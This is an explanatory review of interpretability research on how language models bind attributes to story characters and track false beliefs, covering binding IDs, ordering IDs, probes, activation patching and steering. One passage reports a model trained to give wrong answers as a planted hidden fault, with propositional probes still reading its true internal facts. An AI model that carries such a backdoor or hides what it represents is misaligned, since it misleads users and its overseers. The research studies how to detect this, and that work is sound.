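# Entity binding and belief tracking for story characters in language models

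## The question, and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. When the text is a story, good prediction depends on distinguishing its people and things. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call the basic form of this task the binding problem. For example, given a green square and a blue circle, a model has to connect green with the square and blue with the circle. The square and the circle are entities, their colours are attributes, and binding is how the model marks which attribute goes with which entity within a text. The model has to get these pairings from the text itself, because they hold only there and can't be learned in training.

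Characters add a complication because they can have false beliefs. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think and want theory of mind, and a classic test of it is the Sally-Anne test (1985). Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Researchers have given language models many written versions of this test. But as Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, a model's answers alone don't show how it arrived at them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the computations inside the network. This requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

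### The keys story

One short story will serve as the running example:

> Anna wants to drive home. She puts her keys in the drawer and goes out for a moment. While she is out, Ben moves the keys to the bag.

At the end, the keys are in the bag. This is an attribute of the keys and doesn't depend on what any character believes. Ben, who moved them, correctly believes that they are in the bag. Anna believes that they are in the drawer, which is a false belief, meaning a character's belief that differs from what is true in the story. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of theory of mind in language models, similarly counts a belief as false if the narration contradicts it. It also separates explicit beliefs, which the text states, from implicit ones. Anna's belief is implicit because no sentence reports it, and a reader has to infer it from what she did and what she could not see.

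Anna's wish to drive home is a goal. A goal is a state of affairs that a character tries to bring about, so it isn't true or false as a belief is. Goals and beliefs explain actions only in combination. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from this idea and models how people infer both from what someone does. If Anna comes back and opens the drawer, it is because she wants to drive and thinks the keys are there. She would open the bag instead if she thought the keys were in it, and she would have no reason to open either if she didn't want to leave.

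A character's belief is also distinct from the model's own. A model that answers "drawer" to "Where does Anna think the keys are?" has correctly reported Anna's belief, and it should still answer "bag" when asked where the keys are. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text, but they say in a footnote that this is purely a notational choice. The separation can hold even when a model speaks in a character's voice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used classifiers that tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal state. Prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its output but left that internal measure of truth largely intact. More intensive character training began to shift the measure, most clearly in the larger model, so the separation was found only for particular training methods and could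 fail under others.

### Two hypotheses about what a model holds

The tagged-facts hypothesis is that a model does no more than attach separate facts to a name or a position in the text. For example, "believes the keys are in the drawer" and "wants to drive home" would each carry a mark linking them to Anna, but nothing else would connect the two facts. The closest support comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who found abstract marks, which they call binding IDs, on both an entity and its attribute.

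According to the bundle hypothesis, a model holds a character's beliefs, goals and traits under a common representation, so that they change together and jointly affect its predictions. Changing what Anna believes would then also change what the model predicts she will plan, say and feel. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) is a precedent for this idea. It treats a text as the product of an agent whose beliefs and desires together produce an intention, which produces an utterance, so a passage constrains its hypothetical author's beliefs, desires and intentions all at once. Anna is a character in the text, not its author, so extending this account to her requires separate evidence.

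Both hypotheses predict the answer "drawer" to "Where does Anna think the keys are?" If the model stores tagged facts, it uses the name, the object and the word "think" in the question to retrieve the fact with matching tags. If it stores a bundle, it retrieves the same fact from a larger representation of Anna. Because the question needs only one fact, the answer can't show whether that fact is connected to the others. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires changing one of Anna's states inside the model and checking whether her other states change accordingly.

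### Tokens, layers and attention

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining methods for looking inside models to non-experts. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates that list in a series of layers. Google's small Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and uses lists of 2,304 numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

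Each layer adds something to the list it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form close to this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so it must connect Anna with the drawer.

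Attention computes three shorter lists of numbers from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one token, number by number, with the key at another, and adds up the products to get a score for how well they match. After a rescaling, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the query at the end of the question about Anna has a rescaled score of 3 against the key at "drawer" and 0 against the key at "bag". If no other token matters, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the sum is almost entirely the value from "drawer". Each layer runs many such operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

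Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "Anna" in the first sentence are the same whether she later puts the keys in a drawer or throws them in a lake. Likewise, the activations at "drawer" cannot record that Ben will empty it, and the model does not go back to correct them. Any trace of the move must be in the activations at Ben's sentence or later.

The model also has to process the story without any information about which question will follow. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why a model would learn to store information at particular story tokens, together with something that a later token can match against. When the question arrives, the model can use this match to retrieve the information at the question's tokens. Researchers can use three tools to investigate where the information is stored and what form the matching takes.

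### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To look for Anna's belief, researchers could write several hundred variants of the keys story with different containers, record the activation at the last token of each, and train a probe to predict which container Anna thinks the keys are in. If the probe succeeds on stories that were not in its training data, the activations contain enough information to recover her belief.

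That information may not be her belief. In the keys story, the text always mentions Anna's container first, so a probe could score perfectly by picking up order of mention. Varying the stories so that her container is not always mentioned first fixes this. A flexible probe can also fit patterns that are not really there. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which involves training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe. A low score is also inconclusive, because the fact may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

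Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but changing the activations along the concept's direction in the early layers had no effect on the model's output.

### Interchange interventions

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it. In an interchange intervention, they replace some of the activations in one run with the corresponding activations from a run on another text and see how this affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for this technique, the most common being activation patching.

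Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give a small example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". Given a second text in which the colour is red, it answers "red". The experimenters save the activation from the red run at the token where the answer is due. They then rerun the blue text and overwrite only one small part of its activation at that token with the same part of the saved activation. The answer changes to "red", so that part carries the colour in a form that the later layers use.

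The "part" here is a subspace, a small set of directions within the activations. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the swap is a short sum:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{blue}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{red}} - v \cdot h_{\text{blue}})\,v$$

The activation keeps everything that lies at right angles to $v$ and takes on the red run's amount of $v$.

The conclusions we can draw from a swap depend on how the two texts differ. For the keys story, a good second text is a version in which Anna stays in the room and watches Ben. The names, containers and order of events stay the same, but the right answer about Anna changes from "drawer" to "bag". If swapping in an activation from this version changes the model's answer to "bag", that activation must hold either the difference in what Anna saw or something the model computed from it. If the answer stays "drawer", the activation may be irrelevant,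 or the model may hold the same information in several places, so changing one is not enough.

### When the search creates what it finds

Researchers don't know in advance which directions to swap, so they often train a search to find them. The usual method, distributed alignment search, freezes the model's weights and adjusts a set of directions until swapping them produces the desired answer. Steele and colleagues found their colour subspace this way. The difficulty is that the search optimises the same outcome that researchers later use as evidence.

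Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. In a simple example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in the source text and −1 in the original, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both texts, although later layers would respond if it rose. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them changes the original activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number now has a value it had in neither text, so the later layers respond and the answer flips. A search would identify the diagonal as the place where the model holds the fact, even though the model holds nothing usable there in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the hidden MLP activations of real models. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they argue that the residual stream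 is less prone to this illusion. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret their cases.

More recent work suggests that the problem is wider than one odd geometry. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, including one from Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments, and found that all three push activations away from the values the model produces on its own. This is sometimes harmless, and Grant and colleagues say that it does not by itself make the earlier claims wrong.

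Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, reported a different warning sign. On one benchmark, swapping a trained subspace changed the output a median of two to three times as much as swapping the entire activation that contains it. Because the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they searched for a subspace that reproduced the network's own effect instead of one with the largest possible effect. The usual search also produced effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, which is more worrying for anyone trying to locate a belief.

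Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network and a proposed algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. A match found by searching over unrestricted maps is therefore uninformative. Steele and colleagues cite this problem and guard against it by allowing only linear subspaces, comparing each effect with that of a random subspace, and scoring the result on examples that the search did not use. They put most weight on whether a subspace trained for one purpose also works for another that the search never rewarded, because an artefact is least likely to pass that check.

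### Steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. Experimenters commonly find the direction by taking the average activation over texts of one kind and subtracting the average over texts of another kind. They then add some multiple of this difference while the model runs. Unlike a swap, steering needs no matching pair of texts when it is applied, and the experimenter can adjust its strength.

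If steering along a direction changes a behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour, but this does not show how the model normally produces it. Barez and colleagues warn that one steering intervention may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and that a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered the prompt "Big Ben is located in" towards "the heart of Paris, France" at layer 22, but the same method had no effect at layer 13. The middle layers already contained information about such facts, in a form that a simple added direction could not exploit.

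Across Billa's tests, steering worked best where the concept was already aligned with the words the model was about to produce. This makes steering results for beliefs hard to interpret. If steering makes the model answer "bag" when asked about Anna, it may have changed what the model represents about her, or it may only have made the word "bag" more likely. A question whose answer depends on her belief but doesn't name a container, such as whether Anna will be surprised to find the drawer empty, would help distinguish these possibilities.

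## How a model marks which attribute belongs to which character

Before a model can work out that a character is wrong about something, it has to keep simple facts about different characters separate. Feng and Steinhardt studied this step in 2023, mostly on LLaMA-30B, from Meta's first LLaMA family. In a typical example from their main test, the model read "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and had to say which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", it had to bind Bob to Thailand and then recall the capital of Thailand from training.

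### Binding IDs

According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model labels the pairs as it reads:

1. It gives each pair an abstract mark, the binding ID. The mark doesn't depend on the words in the pair, so the first pair gets the same one whether it consists of Alice and France or of Carol and Peru.
2. At the token "Alice", the model stores the name together with the first mark. At "Bob", it stores the name together with the second mark.
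3. At "France", it stores the country with the first mark, and at "Thailand", the country with the second.
4. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose mark matches Bob's, and finds Thailand.

An abstract mark suits a network that processes text from left to right. The activation at "Alice" can't contain the country, because the country comes later, but it can contain a label that a later token will share.

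The simplest way to store a word and a mark in one activation is to add them. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in the $k$-th pair, the hypothesis is

$$\text{activation at the entity} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{activation at the attribute} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ is a content vector for the word itself, and $b$ is a binding vector for the mark. The activation at "France" is $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$. Entities and attributes have separate binding vectors, so $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ can differ as long as the model matches them.

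This mechanism implies two properties, factorizability and position independence. Factorizability means that each activation holds its own word and mark and nothing else that affects the answer. If we replace the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country in another text, say Peru, the model should answer as if Alice lived in Peru's capital, and its answer about Bob should not change. Position independence means that the model finds an attribute by its mark, not its position, so swapping the positions of the two countries' activations should not change its answers.

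Feng and Steinhardt confirmed the first prediction by swapping activations between texts while holding the activations at the other names and countries fixed. Replacing one country changed the model's answer for only one person. When they replaced both the name and the country in a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person, and its answers about the replaced person were spread roughly evenly over the options.

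To test the second prediction, Feng and Steinhardt relied on how LLaMA models encode position. These models apply a token's position during the attention calculation and do not write it into the activation, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names one token at a time until the names had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. Moving the names had almost no effect, while moving the countries had a small one because the model somewhat favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about. They treated this as a general bias and corrected for it by subtracting each answer's median score before comparing answers.

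### Swapping the marks

A stronger test changes the mark and leaves the word alone. Experimenters can't observe a binding vector by itself, but they can estimate the difference between two of them:

$$\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$$

To estimate $\Delta_A$, the difference between Bob's mark and Alice's, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activation at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the activation at "France" gives $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(2)$, which is France with Bob's mark. Subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" gives Thailand with Alice's mark. After both changes, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt also estimated the corresponding difference for names, and measured accuracy on 100 texts with two name-country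 pairs each, always counting the answer that fits the original text as correct.

| Marks swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model guessing between the two possible answers would score about 0.5, so a score near 0 means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of marks restored the original answers because each name again shared a mark with its own country. This result also helps address Grant and colleagues' concern that such interventions push activations to values the model never produces. If each edit had only damaged the activations, two edits should have done more harm than one. Random vectors of the same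 length had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

Swapping the marks also changed conclusions that depended on the bindings. In a harder version of the task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour a character likes. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping the countries' marks lowered these scores to 0.25 and 0.28, and swapping the people's marks as well brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77. However, the model drew its conclusions from facts stated in the question, not from anything else it held about the character.

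### How far binding IDs extend

If binding IDs are abstract, marks from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts with three people and three countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33. They erased the differences between the marks, which reduced accuracy to roughly that level, and then added difference vectors estimated from the same task or from others. Vectors from the same task gave 0.88, those from texts that list all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, and those from texts about favourite foods gave 0.80. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes, with colours as the entities and shapes as the attributes, still gave 0.71. Vectors from short biographies gave only 0.47, and random vectors gave 0.31.

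In LLaMA-13B, weighted sums of known binding vectors often worked as new ones, so the vectors aren't a fixed set of labels. The vectors for the two entity-attribute pairs had to be far enough apart, because the model confused the pairs when they were close. This suggests that binding vectors occupy a continuous subspace in which the model tells them apart by distance.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the open-weight LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

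Feng and Steinhardt also found that Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions, binds differently in a multiple-choice task that lists the options before the question. In one text, "C" stood for "Negative" and "A" for "Positive", and in another the letters were swapped. The tokens at the end of "Negative" and the option's place in the list are the same in both texts, so if the model used binding IDs, copying the activations at those tokens from one text to the other should change nothing. Instead, it almost completely switched the model's answers, so those activations must have held the letter as well as the option. They call this direct binding. It is possible here because the letter comes before the option, so the model has already read the letter when it reaches the end of the option.

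### Ordering IDs

In the texts about Alice and Bob, the first person named always lives in the first country named. The first mark could therefore mean "belongs to the first pair" or just "came first", and the swaps don't distinguish between these. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argued that models rely heavily on order of mention to match attributes to characters. They call the mark that records this order an ordering ID.

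Dai and colleagues used texts that described seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box Z contains the". For 1,000 texts, they recorded the activation at the box's letter in this final sentence. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, most clearly layer 8, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters.

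To see whether the model uses this direction, they edited the activation of the first box:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

The matrix $B$ maps an activation to its coordinates in the subspace, and $B^{\top}$ maps coordinates back to an activation. The step $v$ has a fixed size, $\beta$ is the number of steps, from zero to six, and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. In one text where Box Z held the coffee, one step made the model answer "stone", the second object, and two steps made it answer "map", the third. Three steps still gave "map", although the fourth object was a coat. According to Dai and colleagues, such repeats occur because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or skip over it. Averaged over the texts, the object that gained most was usually the one predicted by the number of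 steps. The pattern also held for sentences about people selling or moving things, and Dai and colleagues found ordering subspaces in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later token but kept the boxes in the same order. The direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length, so it doesn't just track how far into the text a word appears. This is compatible with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had already marked them, which could not change the order recorded in the marks.

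Binding IDs and ordering IDs differ most clearly when nothing in a text belongs to anything else. If a text only mentions an apple, a Box E and a bell scattered about, there is nothing for a binding ID in the strict sense to mark, but an ordering ID would still record which object and which box came first. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts this way and found that the order values of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. They concluded that the direction mainly encodes order, not the relation between an object and its box.

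They studied activations only at the question, not at the original list, so they could not show how the model first records order or how it turns order into binding. Later work partly filled this gap. Prakash and colleagues found that models also use ordering IDs to track characters' beliefs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) identified an order-based signal at entity tokens alongside two others, one tied to the identity of the word itself and one it calls reflexive. Order now looks like one of several cues that models use for binding, and its usefulness appears to depend on the text.

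### Reading whole facts from the activations

If names and attributes carry matching marks, an observer should be able to use those marks to pair them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces propositional probes, which do this by reading complete facts, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), from a model's activations without asking the model anything.

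The tool starts with four linear probes, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe is applied to every token and outputs either a value, such as "Greg" or "Peru", or nothing. The tool then pairs each attribute with the name whose activation is most similar to its own in the binding subspace. It doesn't need a separate probe for the relation, because a country always means where someone lives and an occupation always means what they do.

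To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and two countries and erased the difference between the marks, so that the model could not tell who lived where. They then looked for small changes to the names' activations and the countries' activations that, in combination, would bring back the right answers. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how strongly each such combination raises the probability of a right answer. The 50 strongest directions, out of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's activations, formed the subspace. The similarity between two activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ is

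$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ holds their strengths. In words, the tool keeps only the part of each activation that lies in the subspace, weights the directions by strength, and measures how far the two parts point the same way.

Feng and colleagues tested the subspace with interchange interventions on texts about three people. Swapping two people's activations within the subspace swapped the countries the model assigned to them. This worked even when one of them was the third person, although the search for the subspace had only used texts about two people. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to produce the desired swap, found a subspace that worked for the first two people but failed for the second and third. The similarity score was less reliable than the swaps because it did not clearly separate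 the second person from the third.

They built the probes on simple template sentences and ran them on the activations of Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each test text gave the country, favourite food and occupation of two people. The texts were template sentences, short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. The scores below are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of facts in both the output and the truth by the number in either. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

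| Text and condition | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

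On ordinary English stories, asking the model directly worked better than using the probes, recovering all six facts in 93% of stories compared with 55%. The binding subspace was essential, since scores on the templates fell to 0.33 when Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random one. They had found the subspace using only names and countries, but it also matched people with foods and occupations, which fits the earlier evidence that marks don't depend on the kind of fact.

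The probes were most useful when the model had been prompted or trained to answer wrongly. The instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the text, so it could have changed how the model processed every name and country. The probes' scores barely moved, which suggests that the instruction changed how the model answered and left the bound facts intact. In the last test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker planting a hidden fault might. After this training, none of its answers were correct. The probes still scored 0.68, although they recovered all six facts in only 9% of the texts, down from 26%.

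Probes were less successful at avoiding gender bias. One text says that the person living in one country is male and the person living in another is female, and elsewhere says that a nurse lives in one of these countries and a CEO in the other. When asked the gender of the nurse or the CEO, the model often gave the stereotypical answer, even though the text determined the correct one. The probes also made this mistake, but less often. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias enters both when the model forms the bindings and when it answers, and that a probe can avoid only the bias in answering.

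These tests all cover a small closed world of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, and every fact is true in the story. A probe of this kind cannot distinguish Anna's belief that the keys are in the drawer from the keys being there.

### When order and meaning disagree

The probes can also help separate binding from order of mention. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends, then say that the latter lives in Germany, and only then that the former lives in France, so the first person goes with the second country. The probes got 44% of these texts right. They would get every one wrong if the subspace held only order, and about 25% right by chance if it held no usable information.

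Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the subspace holds both order and binding. The errors support their reading. In 78% of them, the probes assigned both countries to one person, as we would expect if order linked a country to one person and meaning linked it to the other with similar strength. When the researchers required each country to go to a different person, accuracy rose to 76%. In other texts, they found that "the former" and "the latter" shared binding vectors with the people they referred to, whichever phrase came first, which order alone can't explain.

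The model itself had trouble with unusual orders. Given the sentence "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person in the text. Some of the probes' dependence on order may therefore come from weak bindings in the model rather than an error in the method. This matters for stories because a narrator can introduce people in one order and tell what happened to them in another.

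### How binding arises in training

Transformers have no built-in component for binding, so they must learn to do it. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied this process by training a small transformer, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, from scratch on 450,000 programs. Each program had 17 lines, and each line set a variable equal to a number or to another variable. To find the value of w when the program contains w = j, j = k and k = 2, the model has to follow three assignments. The programs also included distracting chains of assignments that did not lead to the answer.

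The model learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer had to be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. From about step 1,200 to step 14,000, it relied on shortcuts, mostly giving the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the one on the second. This raised accuracy to 56%, because the number at the end of a long chain tends to appear early in the program. In the third phase, which Wu and colleagues date from step 34,000 to step 105,400, it learned a general method for following chains of any length in the data. Accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

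Wu and colleagues traced the general method by changing the number at the end of the chain and swapping activations from the changed program into the original run. In the middle layers, attention heads carried the number from one line of the chain to the next until it reached the variable in the question. But the finished model also kept the shortcut, and when the answer was on the first line, it often still moved it straight to the final token in an early layer. The general method took over only where the shortcut would have given a wrong answer. They contrast this with the usual picture of grokking, in which a model suddenly switches to a general solution late in training and discards the superficial one.

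The marks differed from binding IDs. Wu and colleagues found separate subspaces for the number and the variable's name at the right-hand side of a line, where the value stands. Swapping the number's subspace had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping the name's subspace in 87%. A value that carries its variable's name is closer to direct binding than to an abstract mark. A network can therefore solve a binding task reliably without binding IDs, so correct binding alone doesn't show which method a model uses.

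Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether the architecture or the training data makes abstract marks appear. In their main task, a model saw three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new ones, and had to supply the token that continued the same pattern. Li and Webb swapped the model's internal representation of the pattern and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model then gave the answer for the other pattern. A high rate indicates an abstract representation that doesn't depend on particular tokens. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models solved the task but had a flip rate of only 5%, compared with close to 100% for vocabularies of 500 tokens or more.

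Li and Webb then trained models on a binding task based on the Alice and Bob texts. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" would be "tall", though the real sequences used arbitrary tokens. At the final token, they subtracted the average activation for questions about one pair and added the average for questions about the other. They estimated these averages on half of the entities and tested them on the rest, so the edit could not work by recalling particular entities. Two attention heads in the first layer were mainly responsible for reading the mark.

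The flip rate depended heavily on the data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens and at or near the maximum with all larger vocabularies. It was 100% when any token could be an entity in one sequence and an attribute in another, but 44% when each token always had the same role. Ordinary language mixes fixed and changing roles. For example, Alice is the entity in "Alice has a letter" but part of a fact about the letter in "the letter is from Alice".

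Architecture made little difference in these tests. A multilayer perceptron with no attention, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. Although binding IDs become clearer in larger models, a small network can also learn marks of this kind if its training data require them. Larger size may even delay this learning when data are limited. On the pattern task with a vocabulary of 50, a small two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, while a 12-layer one had a rate of 0% at that point and developed the abstract solution only after much more training. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger model used first.

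The binding test has the same ambiguity as the original experiments with Alice and Bob. The first entity in each sequence always goes with the first attribute, so the vector that Li and Webb swapped could be an ordering ID. Testing sequences that pair entities and attributes out of order, as the texts about the former and the latter do, would show whether varied data lead a model to mark which attribute belongs to which entity or only the order in which they appear.

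## How a bound fact is retrieved, and how it is updated when the story changes

In the account that Dai and colleagues and others developed, a model retrieves the attribute bound to a name by order. Asked what Ann loves, it works out that Ann was, say, the second person in the text and fetches the second food. The clearest evidence came from texts with only two or three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found that order works well at the two ends of a list but poorly in between, where models also rely on two other mechanisms.

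### Three ways to find the answer

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Each person and the thing they love form an entity group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three mechanisms that would each lead to "tea":

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. Tim is in the fourth group, so the model fetches the item from the fourth group.
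- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for the group that contains "Tim" and fetches the item bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. The pointer originates at "tea" and leads back to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism can seem circular, but the model needs it for questions such as "Who loves tea?", where the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the text. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", and a search for "tea" would not find Tim there. Instead, while reading "tea", the model copies a pointer to "Tim" from the "Tim" token. When the question mentions "tea", the question's token collects that pointer and passes it to the final token, where the model follows it back to "Tim". "Who put the keys in the drawer?" is the same kind of question in the keys story.

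Blocking attention between particular tokens revealed this extra stage. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% if the word in the question could not attend to its own earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy stayed at 90% even if that word could not attend to any of the entities in the list.

### One swap, three predictions

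In ordinary text the three mechanisms agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with an interchange intervention. They wrote a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, ending with a question about what Ann loves. The answer is "pie". They then copied the activation at the final token of this text into the run on the original text, which asks about Tim.

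| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | – | tea |

The test covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. Models had to identify, for example, which box an object was in, or who played which sport at which venue.

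In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. Where the positional mechanism was weak, models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came in the middle.

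The test has a weakness in the reflexive row. An activation that makes the model answer "pie" might hold either a pointer to the word or the word itself. To tell which, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. Copying the activation at the layer they had been using did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in a text without "cod".

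### Adding the mechanisms together

They then built a simple model of how the three mechanisms combine. It gives the candidate answer in group $i$ of a list of $n$ groups the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\tfrac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\tfrac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

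Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point, and each $w$ is a weight. The term $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ changes along the list. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. After the swap above, $i_P$ is 2, $i_L$ is 1 and $i_R$ is 3, so "jam" gets the peak of the bell curve. "Ale" gets the lexical weight and "pie" gets the reflexive weight, each plus a smaller value from the side of the curve. "Tea" gets only a value from the tail. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

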